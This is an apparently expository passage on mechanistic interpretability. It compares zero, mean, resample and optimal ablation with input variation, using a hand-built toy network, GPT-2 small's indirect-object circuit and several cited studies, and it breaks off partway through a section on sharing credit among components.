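# Ablating activations or varying inputs: how the choice of intervention changes what a circuit analysis of a small network shows

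## What a circuit analysis is and the two ways to probe a network

In a circuit analysis, researchers try to identify which parts of a trained neural network carry out a particular task and what algorithm those parts implement. A network is in effect a long arithmetic formula, and training adjusts its constants until it gives good answers. Nobody writes down the method the network uses, so researchers have to recover it afterwards. This work belongs to the field of mechanistic interpretability, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. After studying an image-recognition network neuron by neuron, they reported that one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights".

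Any such reading needs testing, which an analyst can do in two broad ways. The analyst can overwrite a value inside the network and watch the output, or feed the network different inputs without overwriting anything inside it and record what happens. The choice has a surprisingly large effect on which parts of the network seem to matter.

### A network with one hidden layer

The simplest useful picture of a network has inputs, a single layer of neurons called the hidden layer, and outputs. Each neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A second set of weights combines the activations into logits, which are raw scores, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one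 with the highest logit. In symbols, the activations are h = ReLU(W_in·x + b) and the logits are W_out·h.

Researchers often say that a neuron "reads" from the inputs and "writes" to the outputs. They mean that its incoming weights determine which inputs activate it, and its outgoing weights determine which logits it raises or lowers.

Here is a network that decides whether two binary digits, x₁ and x₂, are the same:

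- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(1) = 1, whatever the input
- logit for "different" = 2h₁ + 2h₂
- logit for "same" = h₃

The first two neurons come from a larger network that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote out by hand in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The other weights are arbitrary choices that keep the arithmetic easy. The network has only four possible inputs, so a short table gives its entire behaviour.

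| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | "different" | "same" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | same |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | different |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | different |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | same |

One can measure directions as well as neurons. The three neurons' activations are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space, and any unit vector in that space is a direction. The activation of a direction is the projection of the point onto it, which is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. For example, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has activation (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which is 0 when the digits match and about 0.71 when they differ. This direction therefore encodes whether the digits match, which no single neuron in this network does. A "component" is anything whose activation one can read and overwrite, such as a neuron, a direction, a whole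 layer, or an attention head (the unit in a language model that moves information from one position in a text to another).

### What a circuit analysis claims

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is proposed to carry out a given task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The analyst chooses a task and a set of inputs on which the network performs it, breaks the network into components, and finds the ones that matter for the task. The analyst then repeatedly guesses what each of these does and tests the guess, and finally checks the circuit as a whole. The main check is faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's output when the rest of the network is ablated.

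In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuit they found for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron is active on any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which quotation mark the model predicts.

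A circuit analysis holds relative to a task and an input distribution, meaning the inputs the analyst considers and their probabilities. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. In Gao and colleagues' circuit, for example, only some of the nodes kept a single meaning across all the training data.

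A sentence like "this neuron detects quotes" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One is about information, in that knowing the component's activation tells you something about the input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states this as a condition on mutual information, a measure of how far one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information should be high enough that a classifier trained on the activations can predict the property. The paper lists use by the network as a separate condition, and the toy network shows why. The activation along the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 is (h₁ − h₂)/√2, which is about +0.71 on input (1, 0), −0.71 on (0, 1), and 0 when the digits match. From this number you could work out which digit is larger and whether they are the same, which is the question the network answers. But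 the network doesn't use it. The "different" logit depends only on the sum h₁ + h₂, and setting the difference to any value changes neither logit. *Use and usability* (2026), which discusses representation in brains as well as machines, makes the same distinction, stating that information no other part of the system receives has no role in producing behaviour.

A second claim is about dependence: if the component's activation were different, the output would be different. This can hold where the information claim fails. The neuron h₃ equals 1 on every input, so it carries no information about the input whatever. Set it to 0, though, and on matching digits both logits are 0 and the network has no answer. (Set it to its average, which is also 1, and nothing happens. The value one writes in matters a good deal.)

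The third claim, about role, is that the component performs a stated step in a stated algorithm. Breaking h₃ can't establish this, because it shows only that something depends on h₃, not whether h₃ compares, counts or, as here, just supplies a fixed threshold. By Geiger and colleagues' exact standard, a network implements an algorithm if its states can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching change in the algorithm. In the toy case, "h₁ equals h₂" translates to "the digits match". If both neurons are forced to 0, the network answers "same", as the algorithm would if its "match" variable were set to true. If they are forced to 1 and 0, the network answers "different", as the algorithm would if "match" were set to false.

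People easily confuse these claims. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of a language model that refuses certain requests. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable there, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it. Overwriting those activations and finding that the model refuses more or less often shows that the intervention has an effect under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, since other pathways may do the same job. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That figure depends on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so it is better evidence of imprecise wording than of wrong results.

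Joshi and colleagues also hold that claims about what the output would have been on the same input, had some activation been different, are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems much less of a problem in a small deterministic network, because anyone can rerun the input with one activation changed. The open question is which other values to hold fixed during the rerun.

### Ablation and input variation

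Ablation leaves the input unchanged but replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about that input, such as zero, an average, or a value from an unrelated input. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) write the result as M(x | do(a = ã)), the output of model M on input x when activation a is held at the value ã. In the toy network, holding h₁ at 0 on input (1, 0) lowers the "different" logit from 2 to 0 and leaves the "same" logit at 1, so the answer changes from "different", which is correct, to "same". On the other three inputs h₁ is already 0, so the ablation changes nothing.

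Overwriting h₁ removes its normal dependence on x₁ and x₂. Everything downstream is then computed from the new value as usual. The advantage of this method is that the analyst has changed only one thing and can attribute any change in the output to it. The drawback is that the network's internal values may no longer be consistent with the input.

In input variation, the analyst changes the input and lets the network compute all its activations, without overwriting any. Changing the input from (1, 0) to (0, 1) lowers h₁ from 1 to 0 and raises h₂ from 0 to 1, but neither logit changes. Changing it from (1, 0) to (1, 1) instead lowers h₁ and leaves h₂ unchanged, while the "different" logit falls to 0 and the answer becomes "same". The network really produces every pattern of activations recorded this way, but it is harder to tell which activations are responsible for a change in the output.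 Only one neuron changed in the second comparison, but that was luck, helped by the network having just three neurons. In a larger network, hundreds of activations may change at once, and the recorded values alone don't show which of them affected the output.

Sharkey and colleagues note that one can describe a component by what causes it to activate or by what happens once it has, and that a good description covers both. The natural way to find the causes is to vary the inputs, and to find the effects, to ablate the component.

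Gao and colleagues used both methods. The network could still do its task when they froze every node outside a circuit at its average activation, but it performed much worse when they froze only the circuit's few nodes. For a second task, deciding whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the circuit appeared to measure nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Because that average shrinks as the text gets longer, they predicted that the network would make mistakes on long lists. They confirmed this by changing only the input.

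The same trick also worked on ordinary, densely connected models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had read. Those models may average too, or long lists may be hard for any model of this size, in which case the failure is weaker support for the averaging explanation than it first appears. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the behaviour alone.

### Why small networks suit the question

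When two methods give different results on a large language model, it is hard to tell whether one has gone wrong or they measure different things. This is easier to tell in a small network. If the inputs are a few binary digits, one can run all of them and check a claim about every input directly instead of estimating it from a sample. One can also write out the weights and follow them by hand, as above. The right answer is available, so one can check a proposed algorithm against it. Sometimes researchers know the algorithm beforehand. For example, Miller and colleagues tested circuit-finding methods on tiny transformers (the architecture behind language models) whose weights were compiled from a known program.

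Exact checks are also possible for continuous inputs. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into regions, and within each one the output is a linear function. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this property with verification software that can certify that a circuit stays within a set tolerance of the full network across a whole continuous region of inputs. Circuits chosen by the usual method of testing sampled inputs did much worse, and even tiny changes to the input could make their outputs differ from the network's.

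Exhaustive checking has also shown that a circuit that passes the test may be one of many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1. They then tried every possible circuit inside it. Eighty-five of them computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be interpreted in terms of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. Some of these circuits presumably differ only by an idle connection, but discarding idle connections seems unlikely to reduce the 85 to one. The researchers found that preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either.

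Even small networks can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes one with 10 parameters (weights and biases) whose error rate the researchers could derive from the weights alone. The largest network they believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. When they released the collection, they had tried and failed to understand one with 432. Sharkey and colleagues also worry that methods refined on toy models will fail on the systems people care about. That is a fair objection to treating success on a small network as proof that a method works. It is a weaker objection to taking a failure there seriously, because if a method gives misleading results on six neurons, we need some positive reason to trust it on six billion.

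In another small example from Hadad and colleagues, six parts of a network compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and x₂ XOR x₂, and the network combines their outputs by XOR. The duplicates cancel and the last part is always 0, so the network's output is x₂, which the first part computes on its own.

The second part copies x₁. Overwriting it with 0 makes the output wrong whenever x₁ is 1, which is half of all inputs. If we flip x₁ without overwriting the part, the part flips every time but the output never changes. Both measurements are correct, even though the part looks essential under ablation and irrelevant under input variation.

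## Overwriting an activation: zero, mean, resampled and optimal values

Every ablation overwrites an activation with some chosen value. In the XOR example the choice hardly mattered, because overwriting the copy of x₁ with 1 makes the output wrong as often as overwriting it with 0. In trained networks, though, the same component can seem essential or unused depending on the value chosen.

### Carrying out an ablation

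An analyst who wants to know how much a network depends on some component has to settle five things.

1. Which component to overwrite. In a language model this includes where in the text to do it, since a head produces an output at every position.
2. Which input distribution to use. The test inputs come from it, and usually so do the averages and random draws that serve as replacements.
3. Which replacement value to write in.
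4. Whether to overwrite a node or an edge. A node is a component, and an edge is a connection that carries its activation to one later component. Overwriting a node changes what every later component receives. Overwriting an edge changes what one of them receives, while the others still get the original value.
5. Which metric to use for the damage, such as the share of wrong answers, the difference between two logits, or some distance between the old output and the new one.

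The analyst then runs the network on each input, overwrites the activation with the replacement value, recomputes everything downstream, compares the result with the untouched run, and averages over inputs. To test a whole circuit, one can ablate either the circuit or everything outside it and check whether the network can still perform the task.

There is no standard procedure. Miller and colleagues, who divide it slightly differently, into six choices, compared seven published studies of language models and found that no two made the same choice on all six.

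The metric can compare the ablated network's answers with the correct answers or with the original network's answers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the second comparison, partly because a part of a network can score better on the correct answers than the whole network does. An analyst who selected for that higher score would discard parts the network uses.

### Four values and the questions they answer

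Write M(x) for the network's output on input x, A(x) for the component's activation on that input, and M_A(x, r) for the output when the component is held at r instead. Let L measure how far two outputs are apart. The damage, which Li and Janson call the ablation loss gap, is

Δ = E[L(M_A(X, r), M(X))],

where E means the average over inputs X from the chosen distribution. The four common ablations differ only in r.

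| Ablation | Replacement r |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[A(X)], the component's average activation |
| Resample | A(X′), its activation on another input X′, drawn at random and independently of X |
| Optimal | a*, the constant a that makes E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))] smallest |

Zero ablation shows what happens when a component contributes nothing, not even the part of its output that is the same on every input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in language models trained to reason, splits a head's activation into its mean and its deviation from the mean. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The researchers chose zero ablation because mean ablation barely separated the two groups of heads they were comparing, lowering the score from about 60 to about 50 for either group. This seems a slightly uncomfortable reason, since a clearer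 contrast doesn't make a test more accurate. But they interpret their results narrowly, as evidence of what the model needs when a group of heads is switched off completely.

Mean ablation tells you what happens if the component stops varying with the input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call it "slightly more principled" than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for a typical activation. There are exceptions. For a ReLU neuron, zero is the ordinary "off" state, and the neuron h₁ in the matching-digits network is at 0 on three of its four inputs. Li and Janson mention another, dropout, a training method that sets random activations to zero. A network trained this way has learned to cope with a zero as the absence of information. (It has also learned to spread its work over many components, which makes it harder to take apart.)

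The mean may be a value that the component never takes. For example, h₁ is always 0 or 1, but its mean over the four inputs is 0.25.

Resample ablation avoids this, because the replacement is always an activation that the component produces on some input. It shows how the network behaves when the component carries information about the wrong input. Some researchers also use the term loosely for cases where X′ is a deliberately altered version of X rather than an unrelated input. Li and Janson call that counterfactual ablation. It isn't strictly an ablation, because the replacement still carries the information that the two inputs share.

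Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation, which measures how well the network could do without the component's information if every other part stayed the same. There is usually no formula for the best constant, a*, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train networks.

### When the output depends on the component linearly

In one simple case the arithmetic can be done exactly. Suppose the output is y = w·a + c, where a is the component's activation, w is a fixed weight, and c is everything else, which the ablation leaves alone. Replacing a with r changes the output by w(r − a), so the mean squared change is w²·E[(r − a)²]. The replacement carries no information about the input, which makes r independent of a, and the expectation splits into three terms:

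E[(r − a)²] = Var a + Var r + (E[r] − E[a])².

The rest is substitution.

- Zero has no variance and an average of 0, so the mean squared change is w²(Var a + mean²), where "mean" is the average of a.
- The mean has no variance and the right average, which leaves w²·Var a.
- A resampled value has the right average and the same variance as a, so the result is 2w²·Var a.
- The optimal constant under this metric is the mean itself, because any other constant adds a positive third term.

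In the matching-digits network, the logits are linear in the neurons, so the formulas apply directly. Neuron h₁ has weight 2 in the "different" logit, mean 1/4 and variance 3/16. Neuron h₃ has weight 1 in the "same" logit and equals 1 on every input, so its variance is 0.

| Ablation | Mean squared change from ablating h₁ | Wrong answers from ablating h₁ | Mean squared change from ablating h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
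| Zero | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Resample | 1.5 | 5/16 | 0 |
| Optimal | 0.75 | 1/4 | 0 |

Zero ablation gives the same score to a neuron that helps compare the digits and a neuron that never changes, while the other three methods give the constant neuron a score of zero. The mean² term in the zero-ablation score can therefore make it rank components differently from the other methods. A component with a large, steady activation will look important under zero ablation even if it barely responds to the input.

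In this setting, mean and resample ablation rank components in the same order, because one score is always twice the other. If their rankings differ in a real network, something nonlinear is causing the difference.

The formula also applies when an analyst estimates the mean from only n random inputs. The estimate then has variance Var a / n, so the expected squared change is w²·Var a·(1 + 1/n). With n = 1 this is resample ablation, and as n grows it approaches mean ablation. Miller and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced everything outside a published circuit with means. The circuit's faithfulness score rose steadily as they computed the means from more prompts.

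### Deletion and spoofing

The first term in the formula depends only on the component, and the other two depend only on the value the analyst substituted. Li and Janson draw the same distinction for networks in general. An ablation does harm by deletion when it removes information about the input that later parts of the network need, and by spoofing when the replacement inserts false information.

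Spoofing comes in two forms, and resampling h₁ can produce both. Suppose the input is (0, 0) and the random draw gives h₁ = 1. The hidden layer is then in the same state that the input (1, 0) would produce, and the network outputs "different". If the input is (0, 1) and the draw gives the same value, h₁ and h₂ are both 1, a combination that no input produces. The output is still correct in this case, by luck. In a trained network, the later layers never encountered such a combination during training, so their behaviour on it may be more or less arbitrary.

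Li and Janson illustrate the difference between losing information and receiving false information with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. It gives probability 1 to a different label for each input. They measure the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the original and new output distributions match and grows as the new one puts less probability on labels that were likely under the original. If the classifier merely lost the component's information, a sensible output would be 50–50, and the damage would be log 2, or about 0.69. If it instead receives the activation from the other input, it gives the wrong label probability 1 and the damage is infinite, even though the same information is missing in both cases.

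We would like to measure the deletion and keep the spoofing out. No ablation does this perfectly, but Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation comes closest, in the sense that no replacement that is independent of the input gives a smaller gap. The proof is short. Let

g(a) = E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

be the average damage when the component is held at the constant a. Now take any replacement R that is independent of the input, whether fixed or random. Once we know that R has come out as a, the inputs still follow their usual distribution, because R told us nothing about them. The average damage in that case is therefore g(a). Averaging over the possible values of R gives a total gap of E[g(R)]. But a* was chosen to make g as small as possible, so g(R) is at least g(a*) whatever R turns out to be, and the average of g(R) is at least g(a*) too. ∎

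We can check this on h₁, measuring damage as the fraction of wrong answers. Holding h₁ at 0 gives g(0) = 1/4, and holding it at 1 gives g(1) = 1/2, because the network then always answers "different". Resampling sets h₁ to 0 three quarters of the time and to 1 the rest, so the average damage is 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/16, as in the table.

The proof applies only to replacements that are independent of the input. A replacement that depends on the input can do less damage than a*. The original activation, for example, does none. The result also holds only for the metric and input distribution used to choose a*.

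Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all remove everything the component carried about the input, so any excess over the optimal gap must be spoofing caused by the replacement value. The optimal gap may also contain some spoofing, as Li and Janson acknowledge. If every value the component can take signals something specific to the later layers, no constant will produce the 50–50 answer.

### The test on GPT-2 small

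Li and Janson tested how much this matters in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, using a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Each prompt names two people, repeats one of the names and stops just before the other. The model should complete it with the name that has appeared only once, so "Mary and John went shopping, and Mary handed a drink to" should be followed by "John". They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between the attention layers) one at a time, and measured the KL divergence from the model's original predictions.

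For comparison, they also ran counterfactual ablation, taking each replacement activation from the same sentence with different random names. Because only the names differ, the new activation rarely conflicts with the rest of the sentence, so they consider this the best earlier method for isolating the effect of deletion when suitable sentence pairs exist.

| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Average gap |
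|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 | 0.0035 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 | 0.0296 |

For the median component, the replacement value caused about eight ninths of the damage from zero ablation, two thirds of that from mean ablation and four fifths of that from resampling. Treating a zero-ablation score as a measure of how much a component contributes would therefore typically overstate its contribution by a factor of nine.

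The linear formulas only partly fit these numbers. Judging by the medians, resampling typically does a little under twice as much damage as the mean, close to the factor of two derived above. But in the linear case the mean is the optimal constant, while here the optimal constant typically does a third as much damage as the mean. So for most components, the downstream computation is far from linear, and the average activation is a poor stand-in for "no information".

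Zero ablation has a rank correlation of 0.590 with counterfactual ablation, which indicates that it changes the order of the components as well as the size of their scores. If it only inflated every score by the same factor, an analyst could still use it to find the most important components. Optimal ablation agrees best with counterfactual ablation, at 0.907. Counterfactual ablation is not a known right answer, however, so this agreement supports optimal ablation only as far as the counterfactual method is a good standard. The two methods also differ on some components. Their median gaps are nearly equal, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference.

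Li and Janson attribute resampling's poor performance here to the variety of the sentences. The IOI prompts follow several templates, so a random other prompt may differ at nearly every word, and an activation taken from it brings in much irrelevant and conflicting information. They found that resampling did much less damage on a second task, completing sentences like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year, where all the prompts share one template. The same ablation can therefore do more or less damage depending on how similar the inputs in the distribution are.

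The effect also holds for whole circuits. For IOI circuits with 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, ablating everything else with optimal constants did 62% less damage than ablating it with means and 88% less than resampling it. The circuit that other researchers had found by hand also compared better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size improved on it by 29%. Under the other methods, automatically chosen circuits with fewer edges improved on it by about 85%. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, because they think people who had studied the model so closely had probably found the important parts.

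Using optimal constants on circuits could give misleading results. When most of the model is overwritten with constants tuned to preserve task performance, the remaining parts might do the task in a way that the intact model never does. Li and Janson raise this possibility but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many spare mechanisms would waste capacity. I am only partly reassured, because Méloux and colleagues found 85 separate circuits that computed XOR perfectly inside one very small network, so spare mechanisms can exist even where capacity is scarce.

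### How far published results move

The original study of the IOI circuit reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's performance. Performance here is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, and the score is this difference with everything outside the circuit ablated, as a percentage of the difference in the intact model. The study ablated nodes, replaced their activations with means, and treated each word position separately. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other settings. Resampled values gave systematically lower scores than means, though the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated nodes. Ablating at every position, instead of only at those the circuit leaves out, also lowered the score.

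Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score to a median well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit prefers the correct name more strongly than the whole model does, so it doesn't reproduce the model's behavior faithfully. The discoverers had described their circuit as a set of edges, so the edge test is the one that matches their claim.

The scores behind the average also varied widely, reaching tens of thousands of percent on some prompts. Averaging the logit differences first and then taking the percentage gave a lower figure than taking a percentage for each prompt and averaging those.

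Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested five Pythia models on a task where the model has to continue a sequence it has already seen. When they kept only the connections that their search selected for every kind of prompt they tried, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. When they also kept every other connection leaving the same components, as a test on whole nodes does, accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99. A test on whole nodes can therefore overstate how well the proposed circuit performs, because it includes connections that were never part of that circuit.

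They also found a small effect that depended on the replacement value. Their search found somewhat different circuits for prompts made of rare words and of common words, and connections found for only one kind of prompt helped slightly more on that kind. This advantage was statistically significant when replacements were resampled from altered prompts, but not when they were means, and it almost disappeared with zeros. They conclude that resampling probably caused it.

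That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near-chance performance, so any advantage would be hard to detect. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was larger than under resampling, but noisier. The most persuasive evidence comes from the model with 160 million parameters, where the connections still helped considerably under zero ablation and helped equally on both kinds of prompt.

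A 2026 test on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, gives a starker example. The researcher had used a sparse autoencoder, which re-describes a layer's activations as a large set of features with only a few active at a time, and found a feature that responds when a word or phrase repeats. The researcher then looked for the attention head that drives this feature. Setting one head's output to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, far more than zeroing the head that mattered most for the task. Replacing the same output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the activation by more than about 14%, and the apparent circuit of one head and one feature disappeared.

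The test covered one layer of one model, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. The researcher thinks they happen because the model has never processed a head output of exactly zero and reacts unpredictably. The mean² term suggests another possibility: the head may add a roughly constant amount to the feature on all of these prompts, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation keeps. The 57% would then be a real effect of the head, but one that doesn't depend on whether a phrase repeats. When the researcher overwrote a different head, a second feature fell by about 30% under both ablations, so the two methods can agree even within a single layer.

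Zero and mean ablation sometimes agree well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied circuits for six tasks in five language models. Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent, meaning that much the same components turned up from one example of a task to the next. They were not specific, because ablating another task's circuit hurt a task about as much as ablating its own. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific but not consistent. Li and Subramani measured consistency by comparing which components the circuits shared, and specificity by zero ablation. They then repeated the ablation experiments with means and got similar results.

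The findings held under both zero and mean ablation. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97 across 180 combinations of model, task and ablated circuit. For neuron circuits, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the search method used to find them. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and blocks reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit under zero ablation, and by 1.6 points more under mean ablation. For neuron circuits, the differences were 29.4 and 36.1 points. These figures are for one of the two search methods, but the other showed the same pattern. A few individual numbers did change. In two models, one measure of how much the task needed its neuron circuit fell from about 0.5 to under 0.4.

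The form of the claims may be part of the reason. Li and Subramani mostly compared two ablations that used the same replacement value, such as a task's own circuit against another task's, or a circuit against a random set of components of the same size, so any harm from writing in zeros should affect both sides. The Gemma claim rested on the size of a single head's effect, with no second ablation to offset such harm. *Beyond Importance* (2026) fits this pattern. It sorted groups of components in GPT-2 small by comparing the effect of swapping their contents with the effect of deleting them. The two groups it focused on fell into the same category under zero and mean ablation, although the size of the contrast changed.

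How much of the network one overwrites also seems to matter. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested sets of components that appeared responsible for particular predictions of a transformer. Zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven percentage points of each other when the researchers removed those components. When they instead kept only those components and overwrote everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation and 3% under resampling.

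The higher figure doesn't mean the circuit is better. Some components outside it normally lower the predicted word's logit, and setting them to zero removes that effect, so the logit can end up higher than in the intact model. This may also explain the scores above 100% for the IOI circuit. It is a particular problem for faithfulness tests, which overwrite almost the whole network.

### Different questions or wrong answers

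Miller and colleagues argue that ablations give different results because they test different things. Their example is one of their compiled transformers, where the right answer is known. At each position in a text, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One connection in the network carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information and breaks the program, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out.

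An earlier study defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, then tested three automatic search methods that relied on resampling or approximations to it. None fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit by resampling and adjusted two of the methods to work on edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. The network was the same, but the earlier researchers had judged the methods against a circuit defined by a different intervention from the one the methods relied on.

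The neuron h₃ is a smaller example of this, because the network can't work without it, yet it carries no information about the digits. Someone rebuilding the network from scratch would need to know that h₃ is necessary, but it can be ignored when looking for where the network compares the digits. Miller and colleagues write that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only choose between the names.

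The effect of mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. A mean over IOI prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, since that is true of all of them, while a mean over ordinary web text would mostly remove it. Taking the replacement from a single chosen prompt narrows the test further. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can locate the components that process which politician is named, but not those that make the answer a country, since both prompts call for one.

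So results can disagree without anyone having made a mistake, but this explains only the disagreements that come from differences in what is deleted. Li and Janson would say that all four ablations are meant to measure how well the network can do without the component's information, and that three of them measure it badly. On their account, the infinite damage in the two-input classifier comes from giving the later layers false information, and doesn't measure anything else of interest about the component.

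Each position seems right about different cases. When zero and mean ablation disagree because a component has a large constant part, the analyst can say what each one measured and choose between them. When mean and optimal ablation disagree, the analyst can't defend the larger score as the answer to a different question, because both methods replace the activation with a constant and remove everything the component carried about the current input. The larger score then includes harm from the replacement value, so it is not a better measure of what the component does.

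## Varying the inputs: what activations and outputs reveal when nothing is overwritten

An analyst who changes only the inputs does not have to choose replacement activations, but still has to work out which of the changed activations caused the change in the output.

### Four ways to vary the inputs

The most thorough procedure is to run every possible input and tabulate the activations and outputs, as in the table for the matching-digits network. Such a table is enough to settle any claim about what information an activation carries. For example, h₁ is 1 only on input (1, 0), so h₁ = 1 identifies both digits, while h₁ = 0 leaves three possibilities. But the number of rows doubles with every extra binary digit, so twenty digits need about a million rows. For text or images, the analyst has to use a sample.

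A less demanding procedure is to change one factor and hold the others fixed. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, to count black shapes. In their basic comparison, they removed one shape and left the rest of the image alone. Any activation that changed was therefore responding to that shape or to something computed from it. It might not have been responding to the count, since removing a shape also removes black area. Their images contained both single squares and rectangles three squares long, so replacing a rectangle with three squares would change the count while keeping the black area the same.

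The result can also depend on the values at which the other factors are held. In the matching-digits network, changing x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the "different" logit by 2 when x₁ is 0 and lowers it by 2 when x₁ is 1. These changes cancel when averaged over both cases, so x₂ seems to have no effect.

Simplified inputs, such as one non-zero value among zeros, make the arithmetic easier to follow. In a layer without biases, each neuron's activation is then that value times a single weight, passed through ReLU. Simplified sequences are similarly useful for recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time. The network discussed later, which finds the second-largest number, is an example. But simplified inputs don't show how inputs combine. Input (1, 0) gives h₁ = 1 and input (0, 1) gives h₂ = 1, so adding the two responses predicts a "different" logit of 4 on (1, 1). The actual value is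 0 because the network compares the two digits, which neither simple input shows.

Finally, an analyst who suspects that a component tracks some variable v can fit its activation a with a straight line, αv + β, and report the share of the variance that the line explains:

R² = 1 − E[(a − αv − β)²] / Var a.

A value of 1 means that the activation follows the variable exactly. For h₁, with the four inputs equally likely, the results are:

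| Candidate variable | R² for h₁ |
|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/3 |
| Whether the digits differ | 1/3 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 2/3 |
| Whether x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 | 1 |

A fit of 2/3 would not justify reporting that a neuron in a trained network mostly tracks the difference between the digits. The fit also depends on the input distribution. If x₂ were 0 on every test input, h₁ would equal x₁ and the fit in the first row would be 1. Researchers have used such fits on networks trained to do modular addition, where the candidate variables are waves.

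One can also run the fit in the other direction and predict the variable from many activations at once. A linear model trained to do this is called a linear probe.

### Sharing credit among components that change together

Suppose that an output y depends on the input only through the components h₁, …, hₙ of one layer, and that an input factor s changes slightly. By the chain rule,

dy/ds = Σⱼ (∂y/∂hⱼ) · (dhⱼ/ds).

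Each term is a component's effect on the output times the rate at which the component changes with s. Varying s lets us measure the total on the left and every dhⱼ/ds, but not the n effects ∂y/∂hⱼ, so we have one equation with n unknowns.

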